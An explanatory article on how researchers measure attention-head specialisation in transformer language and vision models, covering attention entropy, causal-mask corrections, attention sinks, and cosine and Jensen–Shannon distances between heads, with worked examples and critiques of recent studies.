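# Measuring how attention heads specialise in transformers, and what the measurements can show

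## What an attention head computes and what "specialised" can mean

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. The transformer is the neural network design behind current large language models, and each of its layers runs many heads in parallel. GPT-2-small, an early language model, has 12 heads per layer, and the newer Llama-3-8B has 32. After training, the heads in a layer rarely behave alike. One may attend mostly to the previous word, while another spreads its attention over the whole sentence. Researchers call this specialisation and have proposed many ways to measure it, but these do not all measure the same property.

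### From tokens to attention weights

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to every token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into a score for every possible next token. Training lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the true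 next token a low probability.

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three much shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The query stands for what the reading token needs, the key for what a token offers as a match, and the value for what the head will pass on. To decide how much one token should read from another, the head takes the dot product of the reader's query with the other token's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up). With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and all keys as the rows of K, the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the weights:

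A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. The softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The result A is the attention map, with one row per reading token.

Suppose a head with d = 4 processes the text "The cat sat down", with one token per word, and the query of "down" has dot products 0, 4, 2 and 0 with the four keys. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 0, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so the weights are 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. The head attends mainly to "cat", whose weight would have been 0.85 without the division. Vectors with more dimensions tend to produce larger dot products, and the softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token. The 2017 paper added the scaling because unscaled dot products did worse than a rival method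 when d was large.

Models that predict the next token also use a causal mask, which prevents them from using later tokens to make their predictions during training. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The row for "The" therefore has a weight of 1 on "The" itself, and the row for "cat" divides its weight between "The" and "cat". This means that some of the structure in an attention map is present before the model has learned anything.

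### Where a head looks and what it copies

The head uses its attention weights to take a weighted sum of the value vectors, then multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which returns it to the size of the residual stream. If the rows of X are the tokens' current vectors and A is the matrix of attention weights, the head's output is A·X·W_V·W_O.

The formula has two parts. The product of the query and key matrices determines the attention map A, which describes where the head attends. The product W_V·W_O determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and they justify the split with a thought experiment. Suppose we run a model built only from attention layers, record every attention map, and then run it again with those maps held fixed. The final scores are now a linear function of the input tokens, because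 the model only copies information through fixed matrices.

A number computed from A alone therefore covers half of what a head does. A weight of 0.61 on "cat" moves a lot of information if the value vector at "cat" is large and next to none if it is small. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads attend to certain tokens by default when nothing in the text matches (later work calls such tokens attention sinks). Because the value vectors at these tokens are small, Elhage and colleagues scaled each weight in their maps by the length of the corresponding value vector. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, 2026) reports that, across three model families, scores based on the average size of a head's output identified inactive heads that scores based on attention weights alone missed. A score based only on a sink at the first token missed more than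 7% of the inactive heads on average.

### Why a head's number means nothing

A layer adds the outputs of its heads together, so the order of the heads does not matter. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows that shuffling a layer's heads leaves its output exactly the same, as long as each head's four matrices move together. "Layer 3, head 5" is therefore only a label within one trained model.

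This matters when a model is retrained with a different training seed, the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and often the order of its data. Each seed produces a different model. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used new seeds to train nine more models at each of five sizes, bringing the total to ten per size. Head 5 in one run doesn't necessarily correspond to head 5 in another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the same heads return after retraining, so they compared each head with every head in the same layer of the other model and kept the best match.

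An evaluation seed fixes the prompts, the sampling or the added noise when a researcher measures one finished model. Papers often write just "seed" for both this and a training seed. *Alignment Robustness Depends More on Training than Architecture* (2026), a preprint that compares base and instruction-tuned models from eight vendor families, reports a check across three seeds as part of its evaluation protocol. Agreement among evaluation seeds is good evidence that a measurement is repeatable on that model, but not evidence of what a retrained model would show.

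The weights inside a head are also partly arbitrary. Li and Shen show that multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix leaves every attention score unchanged if the key matrix is adjusted to compensate, although some ways of encoding position restrict the choice of matrix. The same freedom exists between W_V and W_O. Comparing two heads' raw query weights therefore partly compares their coordinate systems, so it is safer to compare the products of the paired matrices.

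Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *For What Reason?* (2026) describes Llama-3-8B as having 32 heads and 8 key-value groups, so each group has four heads. Each head has its own queries and therefore its own attention map, but the four heads in a group are not independent, and any renumbering has to keep them together.

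### Four properties under one word

Some authors call a head specialised when it puts most of its attention weight on a few tokens. This is concentration, and it can be measured for a single head without looking at any others.

Others mean that the heads differ from one another. This is head diversity, a property of a group of heads. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, define "specialization" as the average cosine distance between the attention patterns of a layer's heads, which is near 0 when the patterns agree and near 1 when they have nothing in common. In their small language models, going from 4 to 16 heads at a fixed total width raised it from 0.42 to 0.85 and lowered the validation loss from 2.86 to 2.80. Kerce and Fox read this as a sign that interpretability and capacity can go together. The result also suggests caution in treating diversity as a measure of model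 quality, since diversity doubled while the loss fell by only about 2%.

The two ideas often appear together. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), a study of image models, reports that each head covers a small area of the picture while the average over heads covers a broad one, and presents this as evidence of "spatial specialization and diversity". Checking both is sensible, because heads that all attended to the same small patch would pass the first check and fail the second.

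"Specialised" can also mean that a head has a nameable job, such as attending to the previous token or, for induction heads, finding what followed an earlier copy of the current token. A role score measures how closely the head's attention matches that job, but a head that scores well may still have other jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as helping to compute the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the same head also linked the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words that the tokenizer had split.

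Finally, a head may be specialised because the model depends on it for something. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means switching the head off, for example by multiplying its output by zero. The head's importance is the size of the resulting change in the loss or the model's output. Importance can vary a great deal between heads in the same layer. *HydraHead* (2026) found layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that contain both heads critical to handling long texts and heads that can be replaced with little effect.

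### A toy layer

None of these properties implies another. The table describes a made-up layer of four heads, all attending from "down" in "The cat sat down", with weights rounded to one decimal. Head 4 has the weights worked out above. The overlap between two heads is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of their two weights. The "Overlap" column gives each head's overlap with the other head most like it.

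| Head | The | cat | sat | down | Largest weight | Overlap with closest peer | Weight on previous token | Rise in loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Head 1 has the narrowest attention, but most of it overlaps with head 4's. Head 2 has the broadest attention and doesn't resemble any of the others. Head 3 is the best candidate for a previous-token head, though it divides its weight between two tokens and closely resembles another head. Only head 4 affects the loss, as the last column shows, because of how the value-output part was chosen. In heads 1 to 3 the product W_V·W_O is zero, so they write nothing into the residual stream, whereas head 4 copies information that reduces the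 loss. The figure of 0.5 is an assumption.

If head 1 were instead given a working value-output part and head 4's were set to zero, the attention maps would stay the same, and only the numbers in the table's last column would change. Concentration, diversity and role scores of this kind are calculated from the maps, which are compatible with any distribution of importance across the heads. A measure based on attention weights therefore cannot show, without other evidence, whether the model needs a head.

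The role column also has a weakness, because a low score rules out only the roles tested. Head 1 scores zero because the table tests for only one role. "Cat" is the subject of "sat", so head 1 would have received the maximum score on a test for heads that find the subject.

There is a decent argument that training, unlike building a model by hand, should tie these properties together. Training can shape a head's attention only through the effect of the head's output. A head that outputs nothing gets no signal to sharpen its attention, so a sharp and distinctive attention map suggests that the head was useful for something, at least at some stage of training.

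A difference between heads may have been useful only for fitting accidents of the training data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which two heads must find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. That token carries a signal along two directions. One direction is constant, and the other flips its sign at random from sequence to sequence, so using the flipping direction takes two heads, one for each sign. With enough data, the heads divide the signs between them and the error on new sequences falls. With less data and only a weak penalty on large weights, there is a phase in which the heads differ only because of noise particular to the training sample. Both align equally with the constant direction, and neither has picked up the flipping one. Catteau and colleagues do not call this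 phase specialised, though it would look specialised by any measure of head diversity.

Their calculation relies on an assumption from statistical physics that agrees with simulations but that nobody has proved for this case, and it covers a single layer with two heads, which is much simpler than a language model. It establishes that training can produce diversity that the model does not use. Much of the interest in head measures depends on how often this happens in large models, which has to be tested empirically. Researchers compute concentration, diversity and role scores because they need only a few texts and a forward pass, but they usually want to make claims about what the model relies on or what it will do. Those two claims also differ, since we cannot tell from a rise in average loss after an ablation which answers would change. When does a high value on one of these scores justify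 a claim about importance or behaviour?

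## Entropy as a measure of how narrowly a head attends

The usual measure of concentration is attention entropy, the Shannon entropy of one row of the attention map. If a reading token gives the n tokens it can see the weights p₁ to pₙ, the entropy of its row is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. H is zero when one token receives all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when every token receives the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Nats are hard to picture, so it helps to take exp(H), which works as an effective number of tokens: a row that splits its weight evenly over k tokens has an exp(H) of exactly k.

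If the last attention row of an eight-token text is uniform, it puts 0.125 on each token and has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A row that puts 0.93 on one token and 0.01 on each of the other seven has an entropy of 0.39 nats, or about 1.5 effective tokens. The seven low-weight tokens contribute 0.32 nats of this, and the favoured token contributes only 0.07. The Rényi entropy of order 2, −ln Σ pⱼ², which *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes for every head, is less sensitive to low-weight tokens. It is also 2.08 nats for the uniform row, but only 0.14 for the narrow one.

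Neither formula uses token positions, so the entropy is 0.39 nats whether the weight of 0.93 falls on the previous token or on the first token of the text. In the first case the row looks like the work of a previous-token head, but in the second the head may be doing nothing.

Entropy can also rank heads differently from a simpler measure of concentration, the largest weight in the row. In the toy layer above, head 2 splits its weight evenly between two tokens, while head 4 puts 0.61 on one token and spreads the rest over three others. Head 2 is broader by largest weight, but it has the lower entropy, 0.69 nats against 1.05 for head 4.

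### From a row to a head

To get one number per head, researchers average H over all reading tokens and over a set of texts. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a study of a model for tables of data, that averaging the attention maps before taking the entropy overstates the entropy. If a head puts all its weight on the third token in one text and on the fifth in another, each row has zero entropy, but the averaged row splits the weight evenly between the two tokens and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Averaging over the heads of a layer before taking the entropy, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) does, inflates the value for the same reason.

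The maximum of H grows with the number of tokens, so many papers divide by ln n to get a value between 0 and 1. On this scale the narrow row above scores 0.19. Gupta and colleagues needed the division because their heads could attend to 4 positions in one dataset and 35 in the other, where the maximum entropy is 2.6 times as high.

Dividing by ln n assumes that every row could have spread its weight over all n tokens. Under a causal mask this is true only of the last row. Row i sees i tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed ln i, and a head that always attends as evenly as it can has an average entropy of

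(ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n) / n = ln(n!) / n

For n = 8 this is 10.60 / 8 = 1.33 nats, or 0.64 after division by ln 8, so a head with no preferences appears to be about a third of the way to complete concentration. The highest possible score also rises with the length of the text. For long texts ln(n!)/n is close to ln n − 1, so the highest score is about 1 − 1/ln n. It is 0.77 for 64 tokens and 0.86 for 1,024.

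The remedy is to divide each row by its own maximum before averaging:

corrected entropy = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ Hᵢ / ln i, for i from 2 to n

The first row is left out because it has only one visible position, so the calculation would divide zero by zero. A uniform head now scores exactly 1 at any length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* divides by the log of the number of visible positions in this way, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a paper on removing heads, also adjusts for the context that the mask leaves visible. *Integral Transformer* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring only the last token's row, but this gives only one row per text.

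The correction removes the bias from the mask, but the corrected entropy still depends on the length of the text. A head that always splits its weight evenly between the reading token and the one before it has an effective number of tokens of 2 in every row after the first, however long the text. Its corrected entropy is 0.52 on an eight-token text and 0.24 on a 64-token text, because two tokens are a smaller share of the tokens available to later rows. Whether the head has become more concentrated depends on whether one cares about the number of tokens or the share of the text. It is safest to compare heads on texts of equal length and to report exp(H) alongside the normalised value.

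Tokenisation causes a similar problem. If a tokeniser splits the favoured word in the narrow row into two tokens, and the head divides the 0.93 evenly between them, the entropy rises by 0.93 × ln 2, from 0.39 to 1.03 nats, even though the head still attends to the same word. Entropies are therefore hard to compare between models with different tokenisers, or between two languages when one tokeniser splits the first more finely than the second.

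### Attention sinks

In trained language models, low entropy often comes from an attention sink. The term comes from work on making text generation more efficient. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that models that kept only a sliding window of recent tokens in memory failed once the first few tokens left the window, and recovered when researchers kept four initial tokens in memory.

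Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink head when its rows place an average weight of more than 0.3 on the first token. By this test, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B are sink heads on ordinary text and 91% are on random tokens, so the result depends little on the text's meaning. The share falls to zero when the text is a single token repeated, because the model then represents every copy much as it does the first token, and the extra attention spreads over all of them.

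The mask also biases first-token weight. A head that attends evenly gives the first token an average weight of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, which is 0.07 for 64 tokens but 0.34 for eight, so with eight tokens an even head counts as a sink head at the 0.3 threshold. The share of sink heads also depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% sink heads with a threshold of 0.3, while *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% with a threshold of 0.8, though on different texts. The share can also depend on the special start token that some models expect before the text. When Peng and colleagues left it out, the share of sink heads fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B.

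The most common explanation of attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token is relevant, and weight on a token with a small value vector has little effect on the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token has the smallest, so the head is in effect switched off most of the time.

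*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need a sink to solve some tasks. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model without a sink would put real weight on ordinary tokens even at positions without a trigger. To output zero there, its value matrix would have to erase the content of those tokens, and the model could then not output their average at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all the weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. If ReLU replaces the softmax, the weights no longer need to sum to one, and a single layer can solve the task with no weight on the first token. Gu and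 colleagues' results for a language model of a billion parameters fit this account. When they trained it with unnormalised sigmoid attention, the share of sink heads was 2%, against 45% with the softmax, and the validation loss was only slightly worse (3.10 against 3.07).

Peng and colleagues trace the first token's role as the sink to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output never mixes in other tokens and points in much the same direction whatever the text is. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers respond to this by making the token's vector very large, which gives later heads a fixed target. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, changing just one entry of the first token's vector cut the average attention weight the token received in the next layer from 0.89 to about 0.46.

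Barbero and colleagues also suggest that sinks might help the model as a whole by limiting how much information attention mixes between tokens. Too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart, so a deep model benefits from having some heads that mix very little. In small models that they trained, sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and became common with longer contexts.

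There is also evidence that training favours narrow attention whether or not the task needs it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a single softmax row multiplied by a trainable value matrix. Many combinations of attention weights and values give the same output, including some with evenly spread weights. But gradient descent moves towards a row with all its weight on one token, because a token that starts with a slightly more useful value vector gets more weight, and its value vector then improves faster than the others. The model is far simpler than a transformer, but the result weakens the argument that a sharp attention map must once have been useful, since the sharpness could be a by-product of training the head to produce a useful output.

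### What sinks do to entropy

If a row gives the sink a weight s, its entropy splits into two parts:

H = h(s) + (1 − s) · H_rest

Here h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the choice between the sink and everything else, and H_rest is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to one. If s = 0.8 in the eight-token row, H is 0.50 nats when the head attends to only one of the other seven tokens and 0.89 nats when it attends to all seven evenly. Without the sink, the two entropies would be 0 and 1.95 nats. The sink therefore reduces the difference from 1.95 to 0.39 nats and makes both rows look narrow.

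One answer is to remove the sink's column, rescale the remaining weights and report the sink's weight separately. This works well for moderate sinks, but when the sink takes 99% of the weight, the rescaled row describes a pattern that may hardly affect the head's output.

Because of sinks, researchers interpret low entropy in opposite ways. Sandoval-Segura included low average entropy among 12 possible signs that a head is inactive, whereas others would take it as a sign of specialisation. Gupta and colleagues found both kinds of head in the first layer of their model. Two heads there had a normalised entropy of 0.22 on a multiplication task, but switching off one had the largest effect of any head in the model, while switching off the other had almost none.

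Some sinks carry information, however. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show that the same vertical stripe in an attention map can come from two different computations. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head does nothing. In the other, the value vector is of normal size and the head sends the same information to every token. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, they found the first kind mostly in early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and the second kind in deeper layers. They had to examine the value vectors and the heads' outputs to tell the two kinds apart, because the attention weights are alike.

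Some newer models complicate the measurement further by adding a learned score to the softmax that belongs to no token, so that heads can put unwanted weight on a phantom position. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b puts 34% to 48% of its attention there. The weights on real tokens then no longer sum to one, and the entropy depends on how one treats the phantom weight. For a row with 0.4 on the phantom and the rest spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 1.55 nats if one leaves out the phantom, 1.92 if one includes it, and 2.08 if one leaves it out and rescales the real weights to sum to one.

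Other models pass the attention output through a gate, which lets a head turn off its output without a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that such a gate suppressed the sink in Pythia-410M, but in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, both gated models without a phantom position kept their sinks. A difference in average entropy between two models may therefore reflect where each design puts unused attention.

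### Sorting the heads of BLOOM

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) used first-token weight and entropy together to diagnose heads in BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models. A head counts as healthy if its average weight on the first token is at most 0.50, as a sink head between 0.50 and 0.95, and as dead above that. Heads with low entropy but no sink form a separate class. The share of flagged heads was 44% in the model with 560 million parameters, 36% at 1.7 billion, 38% at 3 billion and 31% at 7.1 billion.

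Entropy contributed little to these figures. Of the 384 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 139 failed on first-token weight and only 3 more failed on entropy alone. The values come from a single prompt, and the entropy is not normalised. Schallon argues that the exact threshold hardly matters because few heads fall between the extremes. That may be true of the model as a whole, but in one set of 18 heads that the paper examines closely, four were above 0.50, and three of those were below 0.54.

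Schallon attributes the sinks to ALiBi, BLOOM's way of encoding position, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Each head in a layer has its own penalty rate. Schallon states that the flagged heads have the steepest rates, but the paper's own table shows the reverse. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the penalty at a distance of 100 tokens is 70.7 for the first head in a layer and 0.39 for the last, which is at the far end of the flagged range. A simpler explanation is that only heads with a gentle penalty can use the first token as a sink from far away. Sinks also form without ALiBi. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, 21% of heads were sink heads with ALiBi, and 20% were with no position encoding.

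In the second half of the study, Schallon tried to repair the flagged heads, whereas other researchers have pruned such heads. Schallon gave the heads new random query, key and value weights, set their output weights to zero so that they would not disturb the model at first, and trained only these heads. After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy, up from 242. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 17.0 to 15.1 on the training text but rose from 21.5 to 28.8 on 12 other prompts.

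Schallon attributes the rise to the narrow training text, and a second run gives this some support. After training on general web text, the repaired model did better than the original on new web text (29.3 against 32.4), though it was still worse on the 12 prompts. But training part of a model on some text usually improves its predictions on similar text. Reinitialising 14 healthy heads along with the flagged ones lowered the training perplexity even further for a short time, which makes it hard to credit the gains to repairing sinks. The share of heads diagnosed as healthy rose from 63% to 99% while predictions on the broader prompts got worse, so that share is a poor guide to the model's quality.

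### Adding distance

Since entropy ignores position, some researchers pair it with a measure of how far away a head attends. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, did this for small image models with eight layers of eight heads. The models cut each picture into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, which serve as tokens. The researchers left out the one token with no position in the grid and rescaled the remaining weights. A head's mean attention distance is the attention-weighted average distance from the reading patch to all patches, averaged over all reading patches and divided by the diagonal of the grid. The models have no causal mask, so dividing the entropy by ln 64 is correct.

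They compared plain training with a recipe that adds three techniques, on three sets of images. The effect was largest on CIFAR-100, where the most local head had a distance of 0.316 after plain training and 0.008 with the full recipe. The head at 0.008 had an entropy of 0.047, or about 1.2 effective patches. After plain training, no head used fewer than about ten effective patches.

They then trained models with all eight combinations of the three techniques and found that the cause was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so that the model has to recognise objects from fragments. The smallest distance was at most 0.024 in every model trained with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every model without it. This gap is wide, but all the models used a single training seed, so each figure comes from one extreme head in one training run. Models with local heads were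 not consistently more accurate. CutMix alone raised accuracy from 48.5% to 55.1%, while AutoAugment, a set of automatic distortions of the training pictures, raised it to 55.2% without producing local heads.

The AutoAugment model also shows why one measure is not enough. Compared with plain training, its attention was somewhat more local when judged by its smallest distance, which fell from 0.316 to 0.254, but more diffuse when judged by its lowest entropy, which rose from 0.55 to 0.76.

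Entropy and distance can also be used together for text if distance is the average number of tokens back from the attending token. The table gives both values for the eighth token of an eight-token text.

| Attention of the eighth token | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens | Average distance back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all eight tokens | 2.08 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 0.93 on the first token, 0.01 on each other | 0.39 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
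| 0.93 on the previous token, 0.01 on each other | 0.39 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Half on the first token, half on itself | 0.69 | 2 | 3.5 |

The sink and the previous-token head have the same entropy but different distances. Entropy is still useful for telling the first row from the last, because their distances are the same. Two heads can match on both measures and still attend to different tokens, for instance if one attends to the subject of each sentence and the other to the latest comma.

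## Distances between the attention maps of different heads

Entropy and attention distance describe one head at a time. To measure head diversity, researchers compare the attention maps of different heads. They take the rows that two heads produce for the same reading token, compute how similar the rows are, and average over reading tokens and texts.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two rows p and q is

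cos(p, q) = Σ pⱼqⱼ / (√Σ pⱼ² · √Σ qⱼ²)

This measure is 1 when the rows are identical and 0 when they have no token in common. *EIT* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages it over all pairs of heads in a layer, all rows and all test sentences to get one number per layer.

One study used such a distance to examine a translation model that mixes the attention maps of different heads. Its heads were the most similar of any model in the comparison, and it translated better than a standard transformer, scoring 28.0 against 27.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Similar heads are therefore not always a fault, although the similarity may not have caused the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues added only a training penalty for disagreement between heads, the heads agreed more but the translations did not improve.

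The cosine formula multiplies weights together, so large weights dominate the result and small ones have little effect. It also does not account for the order of the tokens. A head that attends to the previous token has a cosine of 0 with a head that attends two tokens back, just as it does with a head that attends to the far end of the text. The formula uses only attention weights, so it does not measure what the heads copy.

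Under a causal mask, the first row of every attention map puts all its weight on the first token, so any two heads have a cosine similarity of 1 in that row. On an eight-token text, the average similarity over rows therefore cannot fall below 0.125, however different the heads are. It is best to leave the first row out of the average.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The main alternative compares each row with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

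JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between rows p and q is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69 nats (or 1 with base-2 logarithms), when no token has weight in both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which compares them directly, is infinite whenever q has a zero where p does not. Like cosine similarity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores token order and value vectors, but it is more sensitive to small weights.

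Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the divergence between the attention maps of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. They ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and summed the divergence over all tokens for every pair of heads. They then plotted each head as a point on a plane so that the distances between points matched the divergences as closely as possible. The heads formed several clear clusters, and heads in the same layer were often close together.

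### From pairs to a whole layer

The divergence extends to any number of heads. For M heads with rows p₁ to p_M and average row m, it is the average of KL(pₕ‖m) over the heads. Writing out the logarithm gives two terms:

average over h of Σⱼ pₕⱼ ln pₕⱼ − average over h of Σⱼ pₕⱼ ln mⱼ

The first term is minus the mean entropy of the heads. In the second, ln mⱼ is the same for every head, so averaging over heads replaces pₕⱼ with mⱼ. This leaves Σ mⱼ ln mⱼ, which is minus the entropy of the average row. The result is

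JS(p₁, …, p_M) = H(m) − average of H(pₕ)

Averaging heads before taking the entropy inflates the entropy. The identity shows that the excess equals the divergence between the heads, which is 0 if all heads have the same row and cannot exceed ln M. The exponential of this divergence, exp(JS), is an effective number of different heads. If the heads fall into k equal groups, with identical rows within a group and no overlap between groups, exp(JS) is k.

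Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used this divergence to compare ordinary translation models with models whose heads can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The heads of the sparse models diverged more. However, the divergence also rises when heads become sharper without changing their preferences. If two heads each favour a different token out of eight and spread the rest of their weight evenly, their divergence is 0.19 nats when the favoured token gets 0.51 of the weight, 0.60 when it gets 0.93, and 0.69 when it gets everything. Some of the extra divergence in the sparse models may therefore come from sharper attention. Higher divergence also had no consistent link with translation quality. On English–German, one sparse model scored 26.9 BLEU and the other 25.9, against 26.0 for the ordinary model.

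### A vision transformer trained to divide the picture

The identity helps to interpret *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, which reports both entropies but not the difference between them. The paper adds two training losses to DINOv2, a method for training image models without labels, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output. For the first loss, a random box is drawn in the picture, and only the five of the last layer's 16 heads that attend most to the box are kept. The student is then trained to match the teacher's output for the box alone. The second loss uses the heads that attend most to the area outside the box, and the teacher receives the picture with the box masked.

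The table gives the entropies in the last layer, scaled so that even attention scores 1. The last column follows from the identity.

| Model | Mean entropy per head | Entropy of the average over heads | Divergence between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8841 | 0.9265 | 0.0424 |
| DINOv2 with both new losses | 0.7492 | 0.9166 | 0.1674 |

The divergence roughly quadrupled, nearly all of it because individual heads attended more narrowly, since the entropy of the average map hardly changed. Each image has 196 patches, so if the entropies were scaled by dividing by ln 196, the typical head went from about 106 effective patches to 52, while the average over heads went from 133 to 126. In nats, the divergence rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The maximum for 16 heads is 2.77, so the heads still overlapped a lot. The effective number of different heads rose from about 1.3 to 2.4.

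These figures support the claim that the heads became narrower and more different from each other. They don't show that each head has its own fixed region of the image, because the researchers computed the entropies image by image and then averaged them, so heads that swapped regions from one image to the next would score just as well. The evidence for fixed regions is visual. In maps averaged over the whole validation set, the original model's heads mostly focus on the centre, while the new model's heads focus on different places. Applying the identity to these averaged maps would measure how much they differ between heads.

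The new model separated objects from their background better, with an overlap score of 67.3% against 63.7% on one set of images. But this test uses the head-averaged attention map as the prediction, so it is close to what the new losses trained. When the researchers trained a classifier on the model's features to label each part of a picture, the new model did better on one dataset and worse on two. Its accuracy at classifying whole images with a nearest-neighbour method fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

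### How a shared sink hides differences

Attention sinks distort these measures more than they distort entropy, because the heads of a layer often share the same sink. The table compares three pairs of heads on an eight-token text.

| Weights of the two heads | Cosine similarity | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 on different tokens, 0.01 on each other token | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 on the first token, 0.2 on different tokens | 0.94 | 0.14 |
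| 0.93 and 0.51 on the same token, the rest spread evenly | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Both measures correctly show the first pair as very different. In the second pair, the heads differ completely on every token except the sink, but the sink makes them look nearly identical. Their scores are almost the same as those of the third pair, in which both heads favour the same token and differ only in how strongly they favour it, so neither measure can separate these two kinds of difference. The third case is also realistic, as *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that on long texts, heads mostly favour the same tokens and differ mainly in how widely they spread their attention.

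Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, prove that the second pair is at the limit. If two heads each put at least 0.8 of their attention on the same token, their cosine is above 0.94 and their divergence is below 0.14 nats. In general, if both heads put at least s on the sink, their divergence is at most (1 − s) ln 2. The average sink weight in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, is 0.84, so the distances between many of its heads must fall within a narrow range.

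A sink can change which heads look most alike. In one of Papamichalis and Ruane's examples, a head has weights of 0.90 on the sink and 0.08 and 0.02 on two other tokens. A second head has weights of 0.70, 0.24 and 0.06 on the same tokens, so it splits its non-sink attention in the same four-to-one ratio. A third has 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, which reverses the ratio. The first head has a cosine of 0.97 with the second and 0.996 with the third, so the third looks closer. Without the sink, the cosines are 1 and 0.47, so the second is closer.

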